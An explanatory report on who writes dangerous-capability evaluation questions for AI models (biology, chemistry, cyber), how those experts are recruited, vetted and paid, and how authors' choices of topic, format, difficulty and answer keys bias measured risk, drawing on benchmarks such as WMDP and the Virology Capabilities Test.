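# Who Writes Dangerous-Capability Questions for AI, and How the Choice of Author Biases Measured Risk

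## What a dangerous-capability question is and what its author decides

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, for example with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The models tested are mainly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and some government institutes run their own. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting the results, calls such tests a key component of AI companies' published safety policies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies and governments partly rely on them for highly consequential decisions about releasing models.

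Much of this testing consists of written questions. An item is one question or task, together with whatever the evaluator uses to score it. A multiple-choice item has an answer key, the response that the author or reviewers have declared correct. An open-ended item often has a rubric, a written list of scoring criteria.

### Question sets, red-teaming and trials with people

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorted the main methods into three types in a 2024 taxonomy of biological safety evaluations. A benchmark, or question set, gives every model the same questions, usually with automatic scoring, so that evaluators can repeat the test and compare models. In a red-team exercise, people play the attacker by talking to the model, following up on its answers and probing its safeguards. In a controlled study, one group of people attempts a task with the model, another attempts it with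 existing tools such as web search, and the researchers compare the results.

Red-teaming results visibly depend on who takes part. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1, experts rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). Two chemistry experts rated the model on a par with a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0. Question sets depend on human judgement just as much, but the author makes those judgements earlier, when writing each item and its key, and a reader who sees only a percentage can't see them.

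Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with other sources such as web search, though working definitions differ. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) measures the change in a non-expert's ability, while *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) compares the model with other information tools. Controlled studies come closest to measuring uplift. A question set involves no human user, so it shows only what the model can answer, and uplift must be inferred from that.

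That inference can go wrong. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through a series of biology tasks without instruction. Half had only the internet, and half also had the leading models of the time, which already outperformed experts on some written biology tests. Four of the 77 people with models finished the core sequence, against five of the 76 without. So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a real benefit. The researchers' pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models are also now well over a year old. Still, the benefit was clearer in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues (2026), where novices did their tasks at a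 computer instead of a laboratory bench. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and the models working alone often beat the novices they were assisting.

### How a score feeds a decision

A developer needs a threat model to interpret a score. The threat model states who might cause harm, by what steps, and where an AI model could help. McCaslin and colleagues give a made-up example of a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science education, held back mainly by its lack of laboratory technique. The developer then picks items that test for the missing skill and sets a pass mark. The mark usually comes from a human baseline, which is the score that a specified group of people gets on the same items.

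OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows the whole chain. OpenAI asks whether a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, a level that it calls "High". It supposes that one of the main obstacles for novices is hands-on laboratory skill, and it uses four question sets to test for that. Three of them look like this:

| Question set | Items and format | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score counting refusals as correct |
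| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 322, select every true statement | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108, short answer | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60, choose one of four options | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |

The first two pass marks approximate the 80th percentile of expert scores. The third is the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. Astra passed three of the four sets, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution and kept the matching safeguards in place.

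The margins are small when counted in items. On the 60-item set, Astra got 38 right, ten short of the pass mark. It passed only because OpenAI also counted as correct 16 items that it had refused or not fully answered, on the grounds that safety training can hide a model's abilities. Astra failed ProtocolQA even with refusals counted as correct, but ten more right answers there would have meant it passed all four tests.

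The pass mark is also a choice. Anthropic uses the same virology test but sets its mark at the average expert score, 22.1%. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, so the choice made no difference in this case. Anthropic treats the model as able to help people with basic technical training produce known weapons, and applies protections including real-time filters and controls on who can bypass them. For the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, it relied more on red-teaming. *Review of the CB risk determination* (2026), an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, agreed that the model probably falls short of that threshold but objected that the judgement rests on the subjective ratings of perhaps fewer than ten experts.

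### One item, from idea to score

Each ProtocolQA question describes the bad result of an error planted in a common laboratory procedure and asks for the fix. This format isn't specific to laboratory work and could also be used for questions about baking bread.

Suppose an author wants to know whether a model can help people whose baking has gone wrong. She takes a white bread recipe that works and changes one step. In her draft, a home baker heats 320 g of water to 70 °C, stirs in a sachet of dried yeast and waits ten minutes. He adds 500 g of flour and 10 g of salt, kneads the dough and leaves it in a warm kitchen, but two hours later it has not risen. She asks what he should change. Her answer key is "Use lukewarm water, about 35–40 °C. Water at 70 °C kills the yeast."

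She shows the item, without the answer key, to a second baker, who replies that the yeast was probably stale and that the man should buy more. That answer is defensible, so the author can accept it, discard the item, or add a detail that rules it out. She adds that another sachet from the same box raised a loaf the day before.

An evaluator puts the item to a model ten times. The model recommends cooler water eight times and longer kneading twice. A person or an automated grader (a language model that scores another model's answers against the key or rubric) marks the answers. Eight of the ten are correct, so the item scores 0.8. The evaluator averages this score with those of the other items and compares the average with what a group of bakers scored on the same items. In a set of 108, a single item can move the average by at most 0.93 percentage points.

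### Six decisions

The bread item's author made six decisions, most without mentioning them, and anyone who writes an item about weapons makes the same six.

She chose to ask about one step, mixing, when she could have asked about buying flour or judging when the loaf is done. The Frontier Model Forum divides the making of a biological threat into ideation, design, acquisition, building, release and amplification, and models are better at some of these steps than others. Anthropic's red-teamers found that Mythos 5.1 was very strong at logistics and choosing scenarios but made scaling errors of an order of magnitude. An author who writes about planning will therefore probably measure a higher risk than one who writes about technical quantities.

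She also imagined a beginner as the user. Developers' safety policies differ widely on this. James Zhang (2026) compared twelve of them in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Amazon's policy refers to a non-expert in the subject. The company Magic describes a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power, and some policies describe no attacker at all. Gupta and colleagues were more exact in their own study, where biology participants needed at least one college-level course in a relevant life science but could not have finished a degree in the field. A beginner's questions tend to be basic, so models get more of them right and score higher than they would on a specialist's questions. The higher score doesn't necessarily mean more uplift, because a beginner can often answer a basic question with a web search.

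The third decision is what to leave out as too sensitive. The author had nothing to leave out, because bread involves no secrets. If she had wanted to test knowledge of one bakery's secret process, she could have asked about an ordinary loaf instead and hoped that skill with one implies skill with the other. Her question would then have been a proxy item, which tests knowledge close to the hazardous knowledge because the hazardous knowledge itself can't be safely published. When Ackerman and colleagues mapped the tasks in a bacterial attack, they published the broad categories but restricted the list of 117 tasks to vetted users. Proxy items can overstate risk, because the safe material they test is often in textbooks that the model has learned from. Leaving out a sensitive step understates risk if the model would have helped most with that step.

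The bread key leaves open which answers count as correct. If a model correctly answers "about 100 °F", a rigid grader working in Celsius would mark it wrong. McCaslin and colleagues cite the refusal to accept other units as one way strict criteria push scores below a model's real ability. A lenient key that accepted "something is wrong with the yeast" would raise the score by rewarding a guess. The virology test is strict by design, giving credit only if a response selects every true statement and no false ones.

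The fifth decision is how difficult to make the question. Water at 70 °C is an obvious mistake, while slightly too much salt would be much harder to spot. Harder items lower the model's score. A human baseline on the same items corrects for some of this, because the bakers do worse too, but only if people and models find the same things hard. OpenAI's tacit-knowledge questions are meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field, and answering some would require tracking down the people who wrote the relevant papers. If an answer appears in some little-read document, a model may have learned it in training. The model can then answer an item that the experts miss, which raises the measured risk.

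The last decision is the format. As a multiple-choice item, the bread question might offer cooler water, more salt, less kneading or a hotter oven. A model that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time. A model that knows nothing about yeast can still do better by ruling out the oven, because the dough failed before it was baked. Clues like this are shortcuts, which let a model pick the right answer without the knowledge the item is supposed to test. Multiple choice therefore tends to raise the measured risk, and OpenAI rewrote the ProtocolQA items as short-answer questions to make them harder and more realistic. However, McCaslin and colleagues report that some designers find "select every true statement" tests harder for models than open-ended ones, where fluent writing can make up for limited knowledge.

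### Random error and shared bias

Some of the error that these decisions introduce is due to chance. The author may happen to pick a recipe that the model knows well, or write an ambiguous sentence. Across many items, some of these accidents raise the score and others lower it, so they mostly cancel. If a model gets a share *p* of the items right, and the *n* items are independent draws from all the items that the author might have written, the standard error of the score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so halving it takes four times as many items. For a model that gets half the items right, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points with 60 items, 4.8 with 108 and 2.8 with 322.

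Other errors affect every item an author writes. Suppose the bread author, who once ruined a lot of dough with hot water, always plants a temperature error, although only a quarter of real baking failures involve temperature. If the model solves 90% of temperature problems and 50% of the rest, it would score 60% on a representative set but about 90% on hers. Writing 6,000 items instead of 60 would cut the standard error of her score from 3.9 points to 0.4, but the 30-point gap would remain. A confidence interval computed from her items alone would not reveal the gap, because it reflects only how much her items differ from one another. Detecting it requires someone else to write items to the same brief. With several such authors, a statistician can estimate how much scores depend on the author.

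Ackerman and colleagues describe a related problem in existing biosecurity benchmarks. Ten or twenty questions can all depend on the same piece of knowledge, so a model that learns that one thing appears to have improved a great deal. A low score can also understate the danger, because a model might fail three quarters of the questions while its correct answers add up to fairly complete instructions for one task.

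Hiring more authors only offsets habits they don't share. As far as Ackerman and colleagues know, nobody who builds these benchmarks has ever planned or carried out a biological attack, so every author works from past cases and deduction. If they are all wrong about what an attacker would need to ask, averaging across authors won't reveal the error.

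## Who is qualified to write hazardous questions and how they are vetted

Writing good questions about biological weapons takes practical laboratory skill, an understanding of how attackers behave, and permission to handle sensitive material. Few people have all three. Most virologists have never studied terrorism, and a retired intelligence officer may never have worked in a laboratory. Question writers also lack experience of taking part in real attacks, which is a further handicap. Ackerman and colleagues cite an argument by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart that evaluation depends on question writers being at least as good as real attackers at thinking up misuse. They add that attackers may be more motivated to find a new method.

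### Dividing the work between specialists

One way around the shortage is to split the job between technical and operational experts, as Gupta and colleagues did when they hired people to judge attack plans that volunteers had written. Technical experts had to be well into a PhD in the relevant field, have specific weapons expertise or, for radiological and nuclear plans, have decades of technical experience at a nuclear reactor. Operational experts needed similar academic standing in the study of terrorism or organised crime, or typically ten or more years in the military, intelligence or law enforcement. The researchers filled 78 places with 67 people, apparently because most of the radiological experts also served as the nuclear ones. Non-experts were easier to find, and more than 2,000 signed up.

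However, only someone who knows both microbiology and terrorism can spot some mistakes. Ackerman and colleagues point out that an attacker's production method affects what they have to hide. A microbiologist might therefore write an accurate question about a method that the police would notice at once, and a terrorism researcher might write a realistic question about a plan that can't work biologically.

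Attack skills are easier to find in cybersecurity, where people can practise them legally. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions, and Hack The Box, a training platform with deliberately vulnerable computers. Meta warns that these exercises don't reproduce a real corporate network in which defenders watch and respond.

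### How many experts take part

Published panels in biology range from about ten people to several dozen. Ackerman and colleagues asked ten experts to map the steps of a bacterial attack. The experts' current and former employers included the White House science office, the FBI's directorate for weapons of mass destruction and a medical school. A mixed group of experts and graduate students then wrote the questions. For *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) had 14 experts write 107 tasks that test whether models refuse dangerous biology requests and accept legitimate ones. The largest panel belongs to the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test that both OpenAI and Anthropic use. According to *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, 68 virologists contributed to the test.

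These panels did different jobs, so comparing the numbers doesn't show which test is better. The numbers do suggest that a project can draw on more people when its material is less sensitive. SecureBio left out the virology it judged too hazardous, so it could approach working virologists in general, whereas Ackerman and colleagues wanted people who understood whole attacks.

On a small panel, some topics will have only one person who knows them well, so nobody else can tell whether that person's answer key is right. This problem also arises outside weapons. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which covers ordinary professional work, drew on 49 experts in 12 industries but guaranteed only two qualified people per field.

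### Recruitment and pay

SecureBio found many of its virologists by talking to people at the American Society for Virology's annual meeting. It also recruited many by cold email, but found the project hard to explain that way. Gupta and colleagues recruited through professors, mailing lists and social media.

Each route brings in a particular kind of person. Conference-goers are mostly active researchers, and SecureBio's contributors wrote about problems from their own laboratories. An attacker in a makeshift laboratory would face some of the same problems, along with others that no university virologist has had. Models learn from the scientific literature, so they may do better on the university problems. If so, the test overstates how much they would help the attacker. McCaslin and colleagues want evaluators to disclose this sort of skew. Their example disclosure, for an invented panel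 of 15, states that 13 members were based in the United States and that few had worked directly on weapons.

Developers also use paid marketplaces, the best known of which is Mercor, which hires professionals to produce training and test data for AI companies. Its adverts, mostly undated, are the clearest public evidence on pay. Mercor's *Biology Expert (PhD)* offers $80–90 an hour to biologists in the United States who can write difficult problems for a leading AI developer. Mercor's *Biology PhD (Virus Trial)* offers $100 an hour plus bonuses for taking part in a study of how well models help specialists. Another Mercor advert offers the highest rate for biologists, $125–225 an hour. *Applied Biology Benchmark Specialist*, on a biology job board, offers a lower rate of $60–75 an hour for writing questions that each have one right answer and nine plausible wrong ones.

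Lawyers can earn more, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that rate for a civil rights attorney. People who take tests to provide a human baseline can earn less. For *ABC-Bench*, a set of biology tasks for AI agents, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) paid experts $200 for each task they finished, or $40 an hour for anyone who used the full five hours.

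Most of these are general biology jobs, so they give only a rough idea of what a writer of hazardous questions earns. The rates would suit a recent PhD graduate with spare hours but are probably less attractive to a senior specialist, the person most likely to know what is missing from the literature.

### What each check establishes

Vetting usually starts with degrees and past jobs. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) defines an expert as someone with a PhD in a relevant biological field and at least a year of laboratory work. SecureBio required one year of graduate research, although its contributors averaged nearly six. Liu and colleagues asked for a biology PhD or equivalent industry experience, plus a year of molecular biology and two years of Python programming. They also concede that no consensus exists on who counts as an expert, and they expect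 different groups to score differently.

A degree is better evidence of completed training than of skill in a particular technique. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on SecureBio's test, even though the questions were tailored to the areas in which they said they were strongest. Some may have overrated themselves, but each answer key reflects agreement among only a few virologists, and a competent virologist might disagree with them. The biologists whom Liu and colleagues tested averaged between 20% and 33% on the three tasks, partly because the tasks required code, whereas many biologists would normally have used a dedicated design tool. A panel with the right scientific background can therefore still lack the skills that the test format requires.

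Interviews and work samples come next. The suppliers for *Office Comprehension Benchmark* tested applicants' skills and writing, looked at their previous employers, and had a recruiter or an AI system interview them. According to one Mercor advert for a biologist, the application takes 20 to 30 minutes, during which the applicant uploads a CV, answers an AI interviewer's questions about it and submits a form. An interview like this can catch someone who doesn't understand their own CV, but it can't show whether they are good at laboratory work.

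There appears to be no published case of someone using false credentials to get work writing dangerous-capability questions, although a supplier that caught someone doing this would have little reason to announce it. Genuine experts who let a chatbot do the work may be a more common problem, and checking credentials doesn't help with that. Liu and colleagues checked for this by using the screenshot feature of Upwork, a freelancing marketplace, and comparing each submission with answers that models had produced.

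Some employers also run background checks. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") follows a copywriter called Katya (a pseudonym) who joined a Mercor project. She had to sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. A background check can confirm an identity and may turn up a criminal record, but it can't predict how someone with a clean record will use what they learn. Someone hoping to collect hazardous questions would probably have a clean record.

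A confidentiality agreement adds a legal duty not to share test questions. In the study of novices by Zhang and colleagues, participants agreed not to share the questions outside the study. Such agreements keep sensitive material from spreading, though they don't physically stop anyone from copying a question. They also protect the test, because a leaked question can end up in a model's training data and raise its score without improving its ability. But confidentiality can also prevent readers from judging a finding. Ackerman and colleagues report that models in their earlier experiments gave large amounts of help with the operational side of an attack, but say that non-disclosure and security concerns prevent them from describing those experiments.

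Nationality rules limit who may apply. The Mercor role with the AI interview is open only to a "U.S. person" living in a Five Eyes country (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia or New Zealand). "U.S. person" is a term from US export-control law that covers citizens, permanent residents and some refugees. Under that law, giving controlled technical information to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. Published information is mostly exempt, so the law matters more for unpublished laboratory detail than for textbook knowledge. The rule does not test skill or honesty, and it excludes specialists who are not U.S. persons, however good they are.

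A security clearance means that a government has investigated someone and will let them see the classified information their job requires. It doesn't show that they can write a good question, and an expert who knows the right answer only from classified work can't put it in an answer key for a private company. If a government bases an item on classified information, the item is normally classified too, and a developer then needs cleared staff and approved computers to use it. Published descriptions of expert panels tend to list degrees and employers, so a reader usually can't tell how many members hold a clearance.

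In a version of its *Biology Expert (PhD)* advert for AI safety work, Mercor asks for "sound judgment around biosecurity". This quality matters most, but it may be the hardest to check. No certificate proves it, so an employer can only watch how a new author handles less sensitive material first.

### The same few suppliers

Because experts are scarce, developers often go to organisations that already have a network of them. Four appear repeatedly in developers' reports: SecureBio and the consultancies Gryphon Scientific, Frontier Design Group and Nemesys Insights.

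Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) relies most heavily on SecureBio, using six of its tests. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) give Amazon's account in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*. OpenAI chose Gryphon Scientific for its experience with dangerous biological agents in national security work.

| Developer | Tests from SecureBio | Work by other suppliers |
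| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Virology, advanced biology, DNA design and laboratory automation | Gryphon Scientific: tacit-knowledge questions, long-form questions and their rubrics |
| Meta | Virology, human pathogens, molecular biology | Frontier Design Group: two private sets of proxy items |
| Amazon | Virology | Nemesys Insights: uplift study and audit |
| Reflection | Virology, human pathogens, molecular biology, advanced biology, DNA design, refusals | Nemesys Insights: rubric for an uplift trial |

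Anthropic has used SecureBio's DNA tasks too, according to Liu and colleagues.

The suppliers are less separate than they appear in the table. Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group jointly produced the map of a bacterial attack that Ackerman and colleagues describe. SecureBio's virology test shares four authors with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a public multiple-choice set that Meta and Amazon both use. The contact author for Meta's report is also an author of the proxy benchmark. A small group of people therefore decided what several companies would measure, though this is not improper in a field with so few specialists.

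A gap in a supplier's questions affects every developer that uses them. The virology that SecureBio judged too hazardous is missing from the virology scores of all four developers in the table. Liu and colleagues say that an agent can largely complete SecureBio's DNA tasks by writing code, so the tasks test little of the work that can't be done that way. A developer can write extra questions to fill such gaps, as Meta did with its private sets, but outsiders can't see those questions and so can't tell whether the gaps remain.

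Agreement among several developers is less reassuring when their questions come from the same supplier. Suppose that a supplier's choice of topics typically shifts a model's score by 6 points, up or down, and that each developer's own testing choices independently shift it by another 6. If four developers tested the same model with questions from four unrelated suppliers, the typical error in their average would be about 4.2 points. With one supplier for all four, it would be about 6.7 points, and adding more developers could not bring it below 6.

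Sharing a test also has advantages. Reflection could compare its model with 12 others because they all answered the same questions. A specialist supplier can run a review process that a single developer might skip, and fewer people need to see the hazardous material. Corrections also reach every customer at once. SecureBio noticed that models consistently disagreed with a few of its expert answer keys, and it has since issued a revised virology test with 279 questions instead of 322.

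### What authors stand to gain

Developers want to release their models, so they benefit when measured risk is low or when extra safeguards look sufficient. They also have reason to want an accurate measurement, because a company whose model helped someone carry out an attack would suffer enormous damage. An employee who writes the questions shares both interests.

A consultancy depends on its clients for repeat business. Krishna and colleagues call Nemesys Insights an independent auditor, but Nemesys also ran Amazon's uplift study. Four of its staff also worked with Amazon on the framework by Gupta and colleagues for deciding whether a model gives dangerous uplift, so the firm is partly checking its own work. Still, some of its findings have been inconvenient for Amazon. Nemesys reported that Amazon's model improved the technical side of radiological attack plans, and Amazon added filters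 and monitoring in response, although the overall verdict was that the model stayed below the threshold.

Safety organisations have a different incentive, because alarming results make their work look more urgent. SecureBio, for example, works on preventing pandemics, and philanthropic funders including Sentinel Bio and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported its DNA tasks. It also argues that public models shouldn't give expert guidance on the most dangerous methods, so its results bear on a policy it supports. However, it has published caveats that weaken its case. It says the virology test doesn't measure hazard as such, and Liu and colleagues suggest that their tasks' format may have held back the human experts whom the models beat.

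Biotechnology companies have the opposite interest, because a model that refuses ordinary biology is less useful to them. *BioSecBench-Refusal* has 16 authors, of whom eight list one of two companies, American Wetware or LatchBio, as their affiliation and eight list none. The experts' tasks went through internal peer review, and the tests ran on LatchBio's own platform. Wintermute and colleagues found that many models refused legitimate research at least as often as concealed hazards. This may well be right, but it depends on which tasks they counted as legitimate, and they have published only two of the 107 tasks.

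Hourly contractors may be the least able to slant a result. Katya's managers never told her who the client was or what the project was for. But a contractor who doesn't know a project's purpose can't notice when a question doesn't serve that purpose. Mercor's client cancelled her first project within days of her starting, and people whose work is that insecure have little reason to delay it by raising doubts.

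### In-house and outside authors

In-house authors know the model and the company's threat model, and they can rewrite a question as soon as it stops being informative. The company can also control who sees their work. OpenAI has advertised for a specialist in biological and chemical risks to shape its test plans, update its challenge questions and review what outside researchers submit. But a company can employ only a few such people, and it wants to launch the product they are testing.

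Outside authors bring a wider range of experience, since no developer is likely to employ 68 virologists. They also personally risk less by disagreeing with the developer, at least if they don't depend on it for their next contract. But they may know little about what the latest model can do, and the developer may not tell them.

Many projects combine the two. For example, experts outside Meta worked with Frontier Design Group on its proxy items, and Meta ran the tests and kept the questions private. This adds expertise to the questions but leaves the company in charge of what happens to them afterwards.

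Control over scoring can matter more than who wrote the items. For Reflection AI's trial, in which novices used a model to plan the re-creation of a dangerous virus, Nemesys Insights and two outside specialists wrote a rubric with 14 criteria. They deliberately omitted several important criteria so that the rubric wouldn't be useful to an attacker, which can bias the scores in either direction. Reflection AI also says that the client can adjust how much each criterion counts. Even if independent experts wrote every line of such a rubric, the company could still change the result by changing the weights. Gupta and colleagues recommend setting measurable criteria before collecting any data, which would prevent a company from choosing the weights after seeing the scores.

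## Questions written by experts

In their safety reports, developers rely heavily on biology questions written by specialists. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) came out in 2024, and SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test followed in 2025 with fewer and much harder questions.

### Building WMDP

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted to give researchers a public test, because developers' own tests were private and covered only a few scenarios. They also wanted questions for research on unlearning, which means removing chosen knowledge from a trained model.

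Academics and technical consultants began by writing threat models for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Their model of a cyberattack had four stages: studying the target, finding a weakness and building a tool to exploit it, breaking in, and keeping control afterwards. They paid particular attention to finding weaknesses, which is often the hardest part and can take years when the target is valuable. Their biology model ran from the first idea to release, but they mostly limited questions about release to historical cases because more detail could have helped an attacker.

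Li and colleagues looked for precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, so the items test knowledge that stops just short of being hazardous. If the hazardous knowledge were the recipe for one bakery's sourdough, a precursor would be how to keep a starter alive, a neighbour would be the recipe for a similar loaf, and a component would be how to get steam into the oven.

Each item has four options, and at least two experts from different organisations checked it. The team deleted items that specialists flagged as sensitive. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts reviewed every item in those fields for sensitivity alone. Outside lawyers then helped the team check the set against US export controls. The finished set has 3,668 items and cost more than $200,000.

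That works out to about $55 an item. At the $80–90 an hour that Mercor advertises for biologists, $55 pays for about 40 minutes to write an item, check it twice and review it for sensitivity. Some contributors may have worked unpaid, but there can't have been much time to refine the wrong answers.

### Building the Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio wanted to measure the practical knowledge that virologists pick up in lab meetings and corridor conversations. Its 68 contributors submitted more than 500 questions. Each describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

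Other experts reviewed and edited the questions double-blind. Non-experts then tried to answer the questions by searching the web, and SecureBio dropped any they could answer. Together, the review and the search test removed more than a third of the submissions. Of the remaining 322 questions, 221 include an image.

The 36 virologists had internet access when they averaged 22.1% in their own specialties, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. SecureBio found that the first model to pass the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024.

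Newer models have moved further ahead. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test, something only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for GPT-5.5's successor. Since then, GPT-6 Astra has scored 56% and Claude Mythos 5.1 has scored 58%.

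Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are close behind. Reflection AI tested 13 of them on the 107 text-only questions in the revised version of the test, where experts average 21.1%. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the others because it excludes the other 172 questions, which need images.

### Reading a score of 22%

That average understates how much the virologists knew, because each question has four to ten statements and earns credit only if the test-taker judges all of them correctly. If every question had six statements, and a test-taker judged each one correctly with probability *a*, independently of the others, the expected score would be *a*⁶. On those assumptions, the virologists judged about 78% of statements correctly, o3 about 87% and Astra about 91%. The models are still ahead, but the gap looks smaller than the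 scores suggest.

The same arithmetic applies to mistakes in the answer key. If the authors wrongly classified just 2% of statements, about 11% of questions would have a faulty key, and someone who knew everything would score about 89%. Faulty keys therefore probably explain some of the best models' remaining errors, but not most of them. Epoch AI similarly argued in 2025, when o3 held the record, that a 50% error rate in the test would be implausibly high after such thorough review.

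### One expert against the consensus

According to SecureBio, the virologists scored low because one person often misses the consensus behind an answer key. A model is trained on papers, forum posts and patents from the whole field, so its answer resembles a poll of many specialists. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's account recalls asking several colleagues for advice whenever an experiment failed, because each knew a different technique well.

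Under the six-statement model, five virologists who voted on every statement and made independent errors would score a little over 60%, higher than any of these AI models. Real virologists learn from the same textbooks and supervisors, so they share some errors and would gain less from voting. Still, a small group of virologists might well match the AI models that outscored each of its members.

OpenAI sets the pass mark by comparing its models with individual virologists on the virology test, but with the pooled answers of its experts on the tacit-knowledge questions. Comparing with individuals suits a threat model in which someone works alone and has nobody to ask, but it overstates how useful the model would be to an organised group with several trained biologists.

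o3's score is fairly good evidence that the answer keys capture something real about virology. Guessing on six statements would produce a perfect match less than 2% of the time, and o3 managed 43.8%. Models couldn't do this if the keys mostly reflected the quirks of whoever wrote and reviewed them. Some quirks may remain, because reviewers who see a proposed answer can easily accept it even if they would never have come up with it themselves.

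The answer keys may sometimes be wrong. If the models are correct in the few cases where they consistently disagreed with SecureBio's experts, the test understates their ability. But the models' agreement with one another is weak evidence, because they were trained on much the same text. If hundreds of recipe books repeated a false warning about mixing salt with yeast, every model might repeat it too, and a baker who had tried it would be right to mark them all wrong. The sensible response is to send the disputed questions to new experts who haven't seen the key, or to run the experiment if it is safe.

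Neither remedy scales well. Epoch AI says the virology problems are so specialised that they are reaching the limits of expert consensus, and SecureBio has begun to ask how to measure progress where experts are no longer a reliable standard.

### Proxy items and the real hazard

Li and colleagues believe that a model with a low score on their proxy items probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but they acknowledge that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. A proxy set is therefore better for ruling out dangerous capability in a weak model than for establishing it in a strong one. This made it useful in 2024, but it is much less informative about models that know nearly all of the material.

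Some of the proxy knowledge is also easy to get. Li and colleagues included certain areas of biology partly because a low-skilled person could readily find most of the information online. A model that answers questions in these areas may add little to a web search.

The unlearning experiments give a rough idea of how close the proxies are to ordinary science. Li and colleagues' method cut the biology score of one model, Yi-34B, from 75.3% to 30.7%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only two points. But in another model, Zephyr-7B, scores in introductory virology and computer security fell sharply. Li and colleagues treat this as a fault in the method, which removed too much. It may also mean that much of what WMDP measures is ordinary virology, and that no method could cleanly separate the hazardous knowledge from the rest.

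Experts can write questions closer to the hazard if they keep them private. SecureBio did this with its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which has 100 questions about laboratory work on the viruses that a panel of specialists considered most open to misuse. But some models refuse to answer many of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%, while GPT-5.5 refused hardly any on either this test or the virology test. Unless the developer supplies a version without safety training, an evaluator who asks questions closer to the real hazard can end up measuring a model's willingness to answer instead of its knowledge.

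The case for proxies is that outsiders can't check a private question set or use it to compare every new model. But the choice of proxy affects the result. Reflection AI's own model, Beam, ranked first of the 13 open-weight models on the human-pathogen questions, tied for third on the virology questions and ranked eighth on SecureBio's questions about general molecular biology.

### What experts take for granted

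Experts tend to write questions about problems they find hard themselves. The extreme case is SecureBio's World-Class Biology, a set of 96 open-ended questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. PhD-level biologists average less than 14%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, but rare knowledge isn't necessarily what an attacker lacks. The molecular biology questions are more likely to be relevant, because SecureBio asked a panel which methods any laboratory in the field would need.

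An expert also finds it hard to remember not knowing something. A professional baker might ask a model why her loaf has a dense band along the bottom. A beginner may not know that the band is a fault, or may have given up earlier because he didn't realise that dough needs time to rise. If he never gets far enough to have the expert's question, the model's excellent answer won't help him, and the score overstates uplift. But the model might help him a great deal with elementary problems that no expert thought to ask about, in which case the score understates uplift.

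On the first of these objections, SecureBio concedes that asking a detailed troubleshooting question takes some expertise, but argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can get a newcomer far enough to become stuck. Its questions cover the problems that virologists think people are most likely to fail to solve without experienced help. This is a reasonable defence of using experts, since a beginner can't foresee where a long project will go wrong.

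Trials with actual beginners give less support to SecureBio's position. On the text-only virology questions, Beam scored 52% and Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 50.5%, both more than double the expert average. In Reflection AI's planning trial, 20 beginners each had five hours to work with one of these two models, and 17 scored zero. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, beginners with models did no better at finishing the core tasks than beginners without them.

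These trials make it hard to read a virology score as a direct measure of what a beginner could do, but they don't prove that the questions are useless. Reflection AI's trial was tiny, and one of the ten people who used Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of the group's total. That person's result would matter a lot in a threat model focused on the rare capable novice.

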